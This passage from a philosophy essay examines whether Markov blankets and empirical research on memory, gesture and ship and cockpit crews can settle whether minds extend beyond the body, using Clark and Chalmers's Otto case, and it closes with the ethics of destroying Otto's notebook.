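David Chalmers, who invented Otto with Clark, later raised a difficulty for extended minds that seems to call for such a boundary. Common sense suggests that the world affects the mind through perception and the mind affects the world through action. The blog post *3. The Markov Blanketed Mind* quotes Chalmers as saying that "what precedes perception and what follows action is not truly mental". Otto has to see his notebook before he can use it, so by this standard the entry comes before perception and falls outside his mind.

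The post restates this challenge in terms of blankets, replacing perception with sensory states and action with active states. Michael Kirchhoff and Julian Kiverstein accept the restatement but deny that the blanket has to stop at the skin. If a blanket can surround both Otto and his notebook, the system's perception begins at that wider boundary, and his reading of the entry happens inside the system, as Clark and Chalmers had said. To avoid including everything Otto ever uses, Kirchhoff and Kiverstein count an outside resource only if it helps keep surprisal low on average and over time. The notebook meets this condition because Otto relies on it constantly, but a gun he fired once would not.

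This answers Chalmers only if sensory states still correspond to perception when the blanket moves outwards, which is doubtful. If rain smudges the ink, it affects Otto-with-notebook from outside, much as light affects Otto through his eyes. But we wouldn't say he perceives the rain through the ink. Facchin raises the same problem on a larger scale. Some of Friston's colleagues have applied the free-energy principle to the whole of life on Earth, and it is hard to believe that the biosphere perceives and acts.

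Kirchhoff and Kiverstein's reply depends on the idea that blankets can lie inside other blankets. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, in *The Markov blankets of life*, consider how small systems, each with its own blanket, can assemble into a larger one that also has a blanket. Ramstead and colleagues describe a simulation in which eight cells started with the same model of a target shape, which specified what a cell would sense and signal at each place in it. Each cell moved until its signals matched those the model specified for some place. As each cell reduced its own free energy, the group took on the target shape and the cells' total free energy fell.

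Ramstead and colleagues infer that cognition has no fixed or essential boundary. Blankets enclose cells, organs, people, and people together with the environments they have built, and the relevant one depends on what is happening and what researchers want to explain. Ramstead and colleagues agree with Hohwy that the inside of a blanket is statistically separate from the outside, but they think separation at one scale is compatible with close integration at the next. They therefore offer their view as a compromise between internalism and its rivals.

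They also say that the model which predicts a person's sensations is a mathematical construct that helps scientists explain how the organism changes, not a thing inside the brain. If they are right, Hohwy can't infer that the mind is in the brain from the claim that the model is there. But their compromise doesn't show that notebooks are parts of minds, because, as Rupert argued, one thing can help explain another without being part of it.

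### Blankets in models and borders in the world

Ramstead and colleagues nonetheless regard blankets as real boundaries that biological systems create for themselves. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that this confuses two concepts. In their terms, a Pearl blanket is a feature of a statistical model that researchers use to identify which variables they can ignore when estimating another. A Friston blanket is supposed to be a border in the world between an agent and its environment. The success of Pearl blankets in statistics does not show that Friston blankets exist.

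Their example is the reflex that makes a leg kick when a doctor taps the knee. The doctor's hammer or a command from the patient's brain can make nerve cells in the spinal cord fire, which moves the leg. If we put the brain's command on the inside, the spinal cells are its direct effect, so the rule puts the doctor's hammer in the patient's blanket as the other cause of that effect. Putting the spinal cells on the inside instead does not help, because the leg would also move if somebody else kicked it, and the kick would then be in the blanket. Calling the inside an agent also leads to odd results, such as spinal cells that infer the doctor's intentions from the hammer. To distinguish the patient from the doctor, we have to use what we already know about them.

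Blankets also move when the model becomes more detailed. The hammer strikes a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spinal cord. If we add these steps, the hammer is no longer next to the spinal cells and drops out of their blanket. Similarly, if we add the optic nerve between the eye and the memory of the woman copying figures, the blanket of her memory becomes the optic nerve and the hand. Michael Anderson objects that if the boundary is at the cause closest to the brain, we could keep finding closer causes until we reach the chemicals at the nearest synapse. An internalist therefore needs some reason to stop at the eye, and if that reason is biological, the internalist is no longer relying on the blanket alone.

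The rule about causes and effects also assumes there are no loops, but someone doing long multiplication on paper is in a loop, since she reads the page she writes on. Buckley, in a commentary on the work of Bruineberg and colleagues, says living systems are full of such recurrent interactions, which make Markov blankets highly unusual. Suppose she carries a 2, writes it down, closes her eyes and rests her hand. We can now infer nothing about the figure from her eye and hand, yet if we learn that she remembers a 2, we can predict that there is a 2 on the page. The present states of her eye and hand therefore do not separate her memory from the page. A complete record of what she had seen and written would separate them, but that blanket covers her whole history and is not a border at a given moment.

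Friston and his colleagues have since changed the definition. Bruineberg and colleagues report that a 2020 version depends on which parts of a system directly influence which others once the system has settled into a steady state. This makes it harder to object that Friston simply borrowed Pearl's concept, but it also means that he can't rely on that concept's credibility. Other defenders, including Ramstead and colleagues as Facchin understands them, say that all the blankets are real and that our interests only select one of them. This position is consistent, but it leaves open whether knowing about all these blankets would help us locate the mind.

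### Granting that blankets are real

Facchin, who believes that minds extend, thinks that Markov blankets cannot settle whether they do, even if they are objective boundaries of living things, which he accepts for the sake of argument. If the only relevant blanket surrounds the organism, then using it to locate the mind assumes that minds do not extend. If there are many blankets, then the method we use to choose one settles the question, not the blankets. We cannot choose according to what we want to explain, because extended cognition is a claim about what makes up a person's thinking, which does not depend on our interests. For example, a scientist's decision to study only the hippocampus does not show that the mind is the hippocampus.

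A defender could say that this overlooks the condition that Hohwy shares with Kirchhoff and Kiverstein, which comes from the free-energy principle, not from anyone's interests. On their view, the right blanket surrounds the system that keeps surprisal low on average over the long run. But Hohwy concludes from this condition that the notebook is outside Otto's mind, while Kirchhoff and Kiverstein conclude that it is inside. Facchin adds that the condition is also too permissive. Clothes help people keep their temperature steady for most of their lives, but they are not part of anyone's thinking because they don't process information.

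A reviewer objected that people keep changing their clothes, so no single garment helps in the long run. Facchin replies that someone could wear one indestructible outfit for life. His better example is the liver, which helps regulate temperature and stays with most people for life. If the condition were correct, the liver would be part of the mind.

The condition also excludes things that belong to a mind. Facchin imagines a child who loses part of her brain in an operation and then lives a long life with her abilities intact. That part did not help keep her surprisal low in the long run, but it was surely part of her thinking while she had it. Ordinary development raises the same problem, because growing brains discard many of their connections. Clark's idea that an agent is a process handles these cases easily, since a process can have different parts at different stages. But anyone who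 accepts that a piece of brain can be part of a mind only briefly cannot exclude Otto's notebook just because he has owned it for only a week.

Facchin also argues that blankets make internalism true by definition. If "internal" means "inside the blanket", and the mind is whatever the relevant blanket surrounds, then everything in the mind is internal, including Otto's notebook if the blanket surrounds it. Hohwy notices that his definition makes Clark an internalist. People would still disagree, as before, about whether the inside ever includes anything besides the brain. Being right by definition doesn't help internalists, who had claimed that minds, as a matter of fact, don't extend. A defender could keep the blankets and drop the definition, but blankets would then have no special role in deciding what is internal.

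Researchers still use Markov blankets to describe particular kinds of work, such as translation. In *From Representation to Enactment*, Carl, Mizowaki and colleagues (2025) use one to define the boundary of a translator, who works with a text, dictionaries and translation software. But they also hold that her exchanges with these tools are too fast and too close to divide into brain work and tool work, so that the boundaries between them dissolve. It is hard to see how both claims could be true. The software affects the translator through the screen, and she affects it through the keyboard and mouse. If we had a complete record of what appeared on the screen and what she typed and clicked, we would presumably learn nothing more about her thinking from the program's internal state. In that case there is a blanket between the translator and her software, however fast they exchange signals,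 and we can draw another around the two of them together.

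## Whether extended and organism-bound explanations differ in what they explain

The same exchange of signals between a translator and her software can fit a boundary drawn around her alone or around both. If the choice matters to psychology, drawing the wider boundary should lead us to expect some result that drawing the narrower one does not. Such a result might turn up in three lines of research that defenders of extended cognition have drawn on: experiments on when people use memory instead of a screen, experiments on gesture, and Edwin Hutchins's studies of crews.

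The embedded hypothesis is an organism-bound account that allows thinking to depend on outside things as heavily as the evidence requires, so explanations based on it can include every cause that extended explanations include. Nobody defends an organism-bound account that ignores screens and instruments, which would fail all three tests.

### Remembering a setting or looking it up

In 2004, Wayne Gray and Wai-Tat Fu reported an experiment in which people programmed a simulated video recorder. The channel, day and times they had to enter appeared in a window five inches below the recorder. One group could see these details throughout. For another group, grey boxes covered the details, and people had to move the mouse to a box and click to see underneath. The last group also had boxes, but had to memorise the details before starting.

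The group that had memorised the details made the fewest errors and needed the fewest attempts. The group with visible details came next, and the group that had only the boxes did worst. The latter two groups could have checked every entry against a perfect record, but they often relied on what they half remembered. *The Soft Constraints Hypothesis* (Gray, Sims and colleagues, 2006) explains this by the speed of each method. Recalling a poorly learned detail took an estimated 0.5 to 1 second, while uncovering a box took 1 to 1.5 seconds. People seem to use whichever method is faster at that moment, even if the resulting mistakes keep them in the laboratory longer.

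Gray and colleagues then tested this explanation on the block-copying task, in which people keep looking back at a pattern. Ballard, Hayhoe and Pelz had concluded that people prefer not to use memory, since looking twice took 3 seconds and looking once took only 1.5. Gray and colleagues suspect that this comparison is misleading, because people looked once mainly at the end of a trial, when they had already seen the pattern many times. They covered the pattern and varied the wait to see it. With no wait, people uncovered it 6.4 times per trial, and after a first look of 1.2 seconds they placed 1.9 blocks correctly. With a one-second wait, they uncovered it 4.1 times, and after a first look of 2.3 seconds they placed 2.9 blocks correctly. Across six waits from 0 to 3.2 seconds, people steadily looked less and relied more on memory as the wait grew.

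Gray and colleagues conclude that whatever controls these choices is "indifferent to the source" of the resources it uses and responds only to the expected time spent and saved. Clark takes this indifference as support for extended cognition, and Akagi regards Gray's studies as plausible evidence that human cognition actually extends. Rupert disputes Clark's reading in *Extended cognition and the priority of cognitive systems*.

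There is good reason to dispute that people's indifference between inner and outer stores of information shows that the outer ones are part of the mind. A cook who grows tomatoes when that is cheaper and buys them when it isn't is indifferent to where they come from, but the greengrocer's shop is not part of her garden. On both the extended and the organism-bound accounts, we should expect people to use whichever store is quicker, wherever it is. The organism-bound account gives us this expectation because an organism does better if it uses the quicker source. If the experiments had shown people relying on memory when looking was quicker, or on looking when remembering was quicker, we would have learned that the control of behaviour distinguishes inner from outer stores. That would have made the skin a more important boundary in psychology, though a defender of extension could still have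 said that people favour some parts of their minds over others.

The indifference also applies only to the choice between memory and the screen. To predict what people will do, Gray and colleagues need to know how long it takes to commit an item to memory and how likely the person is to forget it, but for the screen they need to know only how long it takes to reach. There is therefore some support for the single rule for choosing between stores that Dennett's claim suggested, but inner and outer memory still differ in learning and forgetting.

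Clark noticed a difficulty for his own argument, which he called a "Brain Teaser". The thing that is impartial between inner and outer sources seems to be the brain, so the argument for impartiality seems to give the brain a special position. Hutchins replies in *Enculturating the Supersized Mind* that the puzzle arises only because Clark had already assumed that the brain is the essential core of every episode of individual thinking. Hutchins would give cultural practices, such as the way people learn to lay out a sum, more of the credit for assembling a thinking system. That may be a better account of where methods come from, but in Gray's experiments someone still has to choose within a second or so whether to click, and nobody has proposed that a cultural practice makes that choice without a brain.

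### Hands that lighten the load

Susan Goldin-Meadow and her colleagues asked children to memorise a list, work through a mathematical problem and then recall the list. The children who were free to gesture during the mathematics recalled significantly more than those who had to keep their hands still. Goldin-Meadow suggests that gestures do part of the mathematics, which leaves more of the brain's capacity for the list.

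Wheeler (2013), in *Is Cognition Embedded or Extended?*, accepts that this may be right but denies that it makes gestures part of thinking. His smartphone stores telephone numbers he used to remember, which perhaps frees some of his brain for other things, but that alone does not make the phone part of his mind. He also points out that hands are a special case because they belong to the organism, so he distinguishes two versions of the embedded hypothesis. On the conservative version, only the brain thinks. On the radical version, the rest of the body sometimes thinks too, but nothing beyond the skin does. If gestures are part of thinking, the conservative version is false, but the radical one could still be true. To support extended cognition, the reason for counting gestures as part of thinking must also apply to things like pencils.

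In another experiment, Broaders and colleagues asked some children to gesture while explaining their answers to unfamiliar mathematical problems, and asked others to keep still. Some children who could neither solve the problems nor describe a suitable method showed one in their gestures. Those who had gestured were also more likely than the others to learn the method in a later lesson. Wheeler suggests that the children's brains may already have worked out the method, in which case the gestures only revealed it.

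This would explain why their hands were ahead of their speech, but not why making children gesture helped them to learn, because revealing a process does not improve it. The organism-bound theorist has to add that the movement, or the brain's planning of it, affects later thinking. Researchers could test which by asking some children to gesture and others only to imagine gesturing. If imagining helped just as much, moving the hands would add nothing, and the claim that they are part of the thinking would fail. If only real movement helped, the hands would matter, but both accounts could explain why.

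Clark compares gesture to a turbocharger because the person who benefits from it also produces it. He says that in such cases the difference between affecting a thought process and being part of one "looks much less clear". Wheeler replies that if the difference is unclear, the evidence favours neither side, and the embedded hypothesis is preferable as the less disruptive theory. Clark would need a separate argument for giving up the distinction between causes and parts before the usefulness of the loop between thinker and gesture could show that the whole loop is thinking.

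Wheeler compares gesture with a system that Baca and Kornfeind built for rowers. Sensors on an indoor rowing machine measure the forces a rower produces, and a screen displays them so that she can adjust her stroke. This information about her own movements improves her rowing, yet hardly anyone would call it part of the change in her body. The comparison works well for the children who learned more from a later lesson, because their feedback also came before the improvement. It works less well for the children with the list, since their gestures helped while they were reasoning. A closer comparison for them would be a rower who uses the screen during a race, where it is harder to say whether reading the screen is part of how she rows.

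### What a crew remembers

Hutchins, an anthropologist, studied cases in which no single person does the whole task. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), he describes an airliner preparing to land. As it slows down, the pilots extend panels that change the shape of the wings, and each shape is safe only above a certain speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight. The pilots work out the weight, find the card for it in a booklet and put the card where both of them can see it. Then they slide small markers, known as speed bugs, around the airspeed dial to the speeds on the card, so that they can compare the needle with the markers instead of remembering numbers. Hutchins argues that the markers are part of how the cockpit remembers the speeds, and not just aids to the pilots' memory.

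His book *Cognition in the Wild*, from the same year, describes how a navigation team on a US Navy ship works out the ship's position near land. Sailors on each side of the ship sight landmarks and report their bearings, another sailor records them, and another draws them as lines on a chart. If three lines cross in a small triangle, the ship is almost certainly there. A large triangle shows that something has gone wrong, which no sailor taking bearings could have discovered from his own sighting. When the ship's gyrocompass failed, the team had to correct each bearing by hand. They gradually settled into an efficient way of dividing the arithmetic that none of them had planned.

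On the wide account, the team's accuracy should depend on how bearings pass from telescope to notebook to chart, and should change if someone rearranges that route, even if every sailor is as skilled as before. An organism-bound theorist should expect the same, provided she describes what each sailor sees, hears and does next. Pöyhönen objects that treating the members as separate systems leaves out how they affect one another, and that anyone who fills this gap ends up describing an extended mechanism. He is right that the gap needs filling, but the organism-bound theorist can describe a mechanism that includes several people and a chart while holding that only the people think. Economists likewise explain prices by the interactions of many buyers without concluding that a market has beliefs.

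The question of why the triangle was small is not about any sailor's mind, and looking for the answer inside one would be a mistake. This supports Hutchins's choice of the team as the unit to study, but it doesn't show that the chart is part of the plotter's mind or that the speed bugs are part of the captain's. The extended cognition hypothesis is about what belongs to a person's thinking, whereas if anything in the cockpit has an extended memory, it is the crew together with its instruments.

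| Research | What to expect if the thinking includes the outside part | What to expect if it doesn't | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory or screen | People use whichever store costs less time | The same, because people use the quicker source | Learning and forgetting need a separate account for the inner store |
| Gesture | Stopping the hands interrupts the thinking, so people recall less | Stopping the hands removes an aid, so people recall less | Whether the movement matters or only its planning |
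| Crews | Rearranging people and instruments changes what the crew can do | The same, if the account covers what each person sees and hears | The fact to explain is about the crew, not a person |

The middle two columns differ only in how they describe the outside part. Evidence could still count against extension in a particular case by showing that the outside thing does nothing useful, but showing that it is useful can't count against the embedded hypothesis, which already allows for such help.

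### When the explanations tie

Sprevak's argument in *Inference to the hypothesis of extended cognition* applies here. A detective can infer that the butler did it only if the butler's guilt explains the evidence better than anyone else's. According to Murphy, in *Pluralist Explanationism and the Extended Mind*, the rival in Sprevak's argument is the embedded hypothesis, and explanatory virtues don't meaningfully distinguish it from the extended one. Neither Clark's side nor Rupert's can therefore defend its hypothesis as the better explanation.

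In Rupert's work on memory, a category covering both notebooks and brains predicted less than a category of inner memory alone. That loss comes from putting unlike things in one category. Pöyhönen points out that the parts of a mechanism need not resemble each other, and that a defender of extension can say that a brain and a notebook work together without saying that both contain memories. Sprevak's tie is between this more careful version of extension and the embedded hypothesis, so Rupert's result is not an exception to it. The tie does not support the claim that Otto's notebook entry is a belief, because Clark and Chalmers put the entry in the same category as Inga's memory.

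In *The Varieties of Externalism*, Susan Hurley argued that we should first find out which explanations work, then use them to decide which outside factors are parts of the mind and which are only causes. She said her opponents assume without argument that parts are inside and causes outside. This is a fair criticism of anyone who dismisses an extended explanation because it counts outside factors as parts. But her advice helps only when one explanation works better than the other. In Gray's experiments, the extended and organism-bound explanations both include the screen, its delay and the person's memory, and they work equally well.

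In *Extended cognition and the priority of cognitive systems*, Rupert argues for breaking the tie in favor of the more conservative or simpler theory. Hvorecký and Miłkowski similarly think that the extended approach may match its rivals in consistency and fit with the evidence but do worse on simplicity, generality and unification, partly because of cognitive bloat and partly because outside tools are so varied.

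The simplicity argument slightly favours the organism-bound account of the video recorder case. Both accounts need the person, the boxes and the time involved. The extended account adds that the boxes are part of her thinking, but this yields no further predictions. Conservatism again depends on which existing research one counts, since treating each pilot separately would disrupt the work of researchers who follow Hutchins. A tie-breaker that depends on a field's history may help its researchers decide how to proceed, but it is weak evidence about where thinking happens.

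### A boundary that moves with the question

Pöyhönen accepts that different fields will draw different boundaries, and thinks they should. He starts from the idea that explanations answer contrastive questions, which ask why one thing happened rather than another. For a given set of such questions, he says, a cognitive system should include all and only the components of a mechanism needed to explain the contrasts. Differences in the hippocampus, for example, often explain why one person takes the right turning and another the wrong one. The heart is also necessary for remembering a route, but it doesn't explain this difference, because it is beating in both people.

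He gives the example of a device that lets blind people recover some vision by sending pictures from a head-mounted camera to a display on the tongue. How much detail they see depends partly on the device. The device may therefore be part of the explanation for why one person sees more detail than another, and so part of the system.

Pöyhönen can also use this approach to reply to Sprevak. He regards extended cognition as a strategy for classifying things, not a hypothesis that could be true or false, so it doesn't need to win an inference to the best explanation. He thinks scientists should instead judge each classification by how well it answers the questions of a particular field. Laboratory studies of memory give precise results that may not hold elsewhere, while studies in everyday settings apply more widely but are harder to control.

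Pöyhönen argues that a research field fixes the boundary of the mind, because researchers inherit their questions from a field whose members share problems and methods, rather than choosing them one by one. This is a reply to critics who may suspect that the account lets anyone draw the boundary wherever they want.

His criterion has trouble with Gray's experiments, however. The groups in the last block-copying experiment differed only in how long the computer kept the pattern covered, so the delay explains why one group looked less often than another. By the criterion, the timer that produced the delay seems to be part of the cognitive system, but neither side in the debate would include it. Pöyhönen can reply that the timer only acts on the mechanism and is not a component of it. But then he needs to know what the components are before he applies the criterion, which was supposed to identify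 them.

One of his own examples raises the same problem. The way a mother talks with her child about past events affects how the child's autobiographical memory develops, which helps explain why adults differ in what they can remember. This is a good reason to study families, but surely not to count a conversation in 1990 as part of someone's memory today. He says such an explanation covers a system that is at once social, cultural, cognitive and neural, which sounds much more like a list of relevant causes than a mind.

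Even if the criterion worked, a boundary that moves with the question might not individuate anything. Within one field it can, because the field's questions fix which events belong to a process. Similarly, geographers get different populations for London depending on whether they count the old City, the area under the mayor or the region from which people commute. Each total is definite, and the differences don't make London unreal. In the same way, a psychologist studying how people use written methods can count writing the carried 2 as a step in working out 343 × 822, while one studying attention can count it as an action that the calculation prompted.

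Pluralism works less well for questions about the person doing the sum. If someone asks whether she carried the 2 correctly, the answer has to be about her, whatever the asker's field. Pluralists can keep the organism as the unit for such questions, but that gives the organism's boundary a wider use than the others. Pluralism works worst for beliefs. Suppose Otto tells a friend he doesn't know where the museum is, although he has written in his notebook that it is on 53rd Street. Whether he is lying depends partly on what he believes, and the friend won't accept that he believes the address for the purposes of one discipline but not another.

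The nested boundaries of Ramstead and colleagues don't remove this difficulty. They allow both a person and a person with a notebook to be systems, but we still have to say which of them has the belief. Pluralism is therefore a reasonable account of how scientists divide up mechanisms but a poor one of what a particular person believes.

### Breaking a notebook

The extended hypothesis has no consequences for laboratory experiments, but it might seem to have consequences for moral and legal judgements. Adam Carter and Orestis Palermos argue that if a device is properly integrated into someone's cognition, intentionally damaging it is a personal assault. Burning Otto's notebook would then be more like injuring his brain than burning his coat.

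In *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition*, Ruiz Rivera (2026) argues that calling damage to Otto's notebook "assault" adds nothing to the ethical verdict. He first objects to the account of extension on which Carter and Palermos rely, because it invites cognitive bloat and conflicts with the common assumption that some cognitive processes are wholly in the brain. But he doesn't reject extended cognition altogether, so he also asks what would follow if it were true. In that case, he argues, "assault" either merely restates the claim that the notebook is part of Otto or adds a claim about how serious the damage is. The claim about seriousness depends on the mistaken idea that our ethical right against assault protects us more strongly than our right against damage to property.

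Someone who regards Otto's notebook as a tool can condemn the person who burned it just as severely as someone who regards it as part of his mind. Burning it is so bad because Otto can no longer find his way to places he knows or look up what he has learned, and both can count these harms. Many assaults are worse than most vandalism, but whether an act is assault or property damage doesn't settle how wrong it is. A light shove is an assault, yet it is usually a lesser wrong than smashing someone's wheelchair, which is damage to property.

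The law is different in one respect, because the category of an offence can determine the charge and the sentence. Reclassifying the notebook might therefore change what happens to the person who burned it. Ruiz Rivera argues that the extended mind framework cannot reliably ground legal protections. Legislators who think that destroying a disabled person's memory aid deserves a heavier penalty can set one directly, without first deciding where Otto's mind ends.
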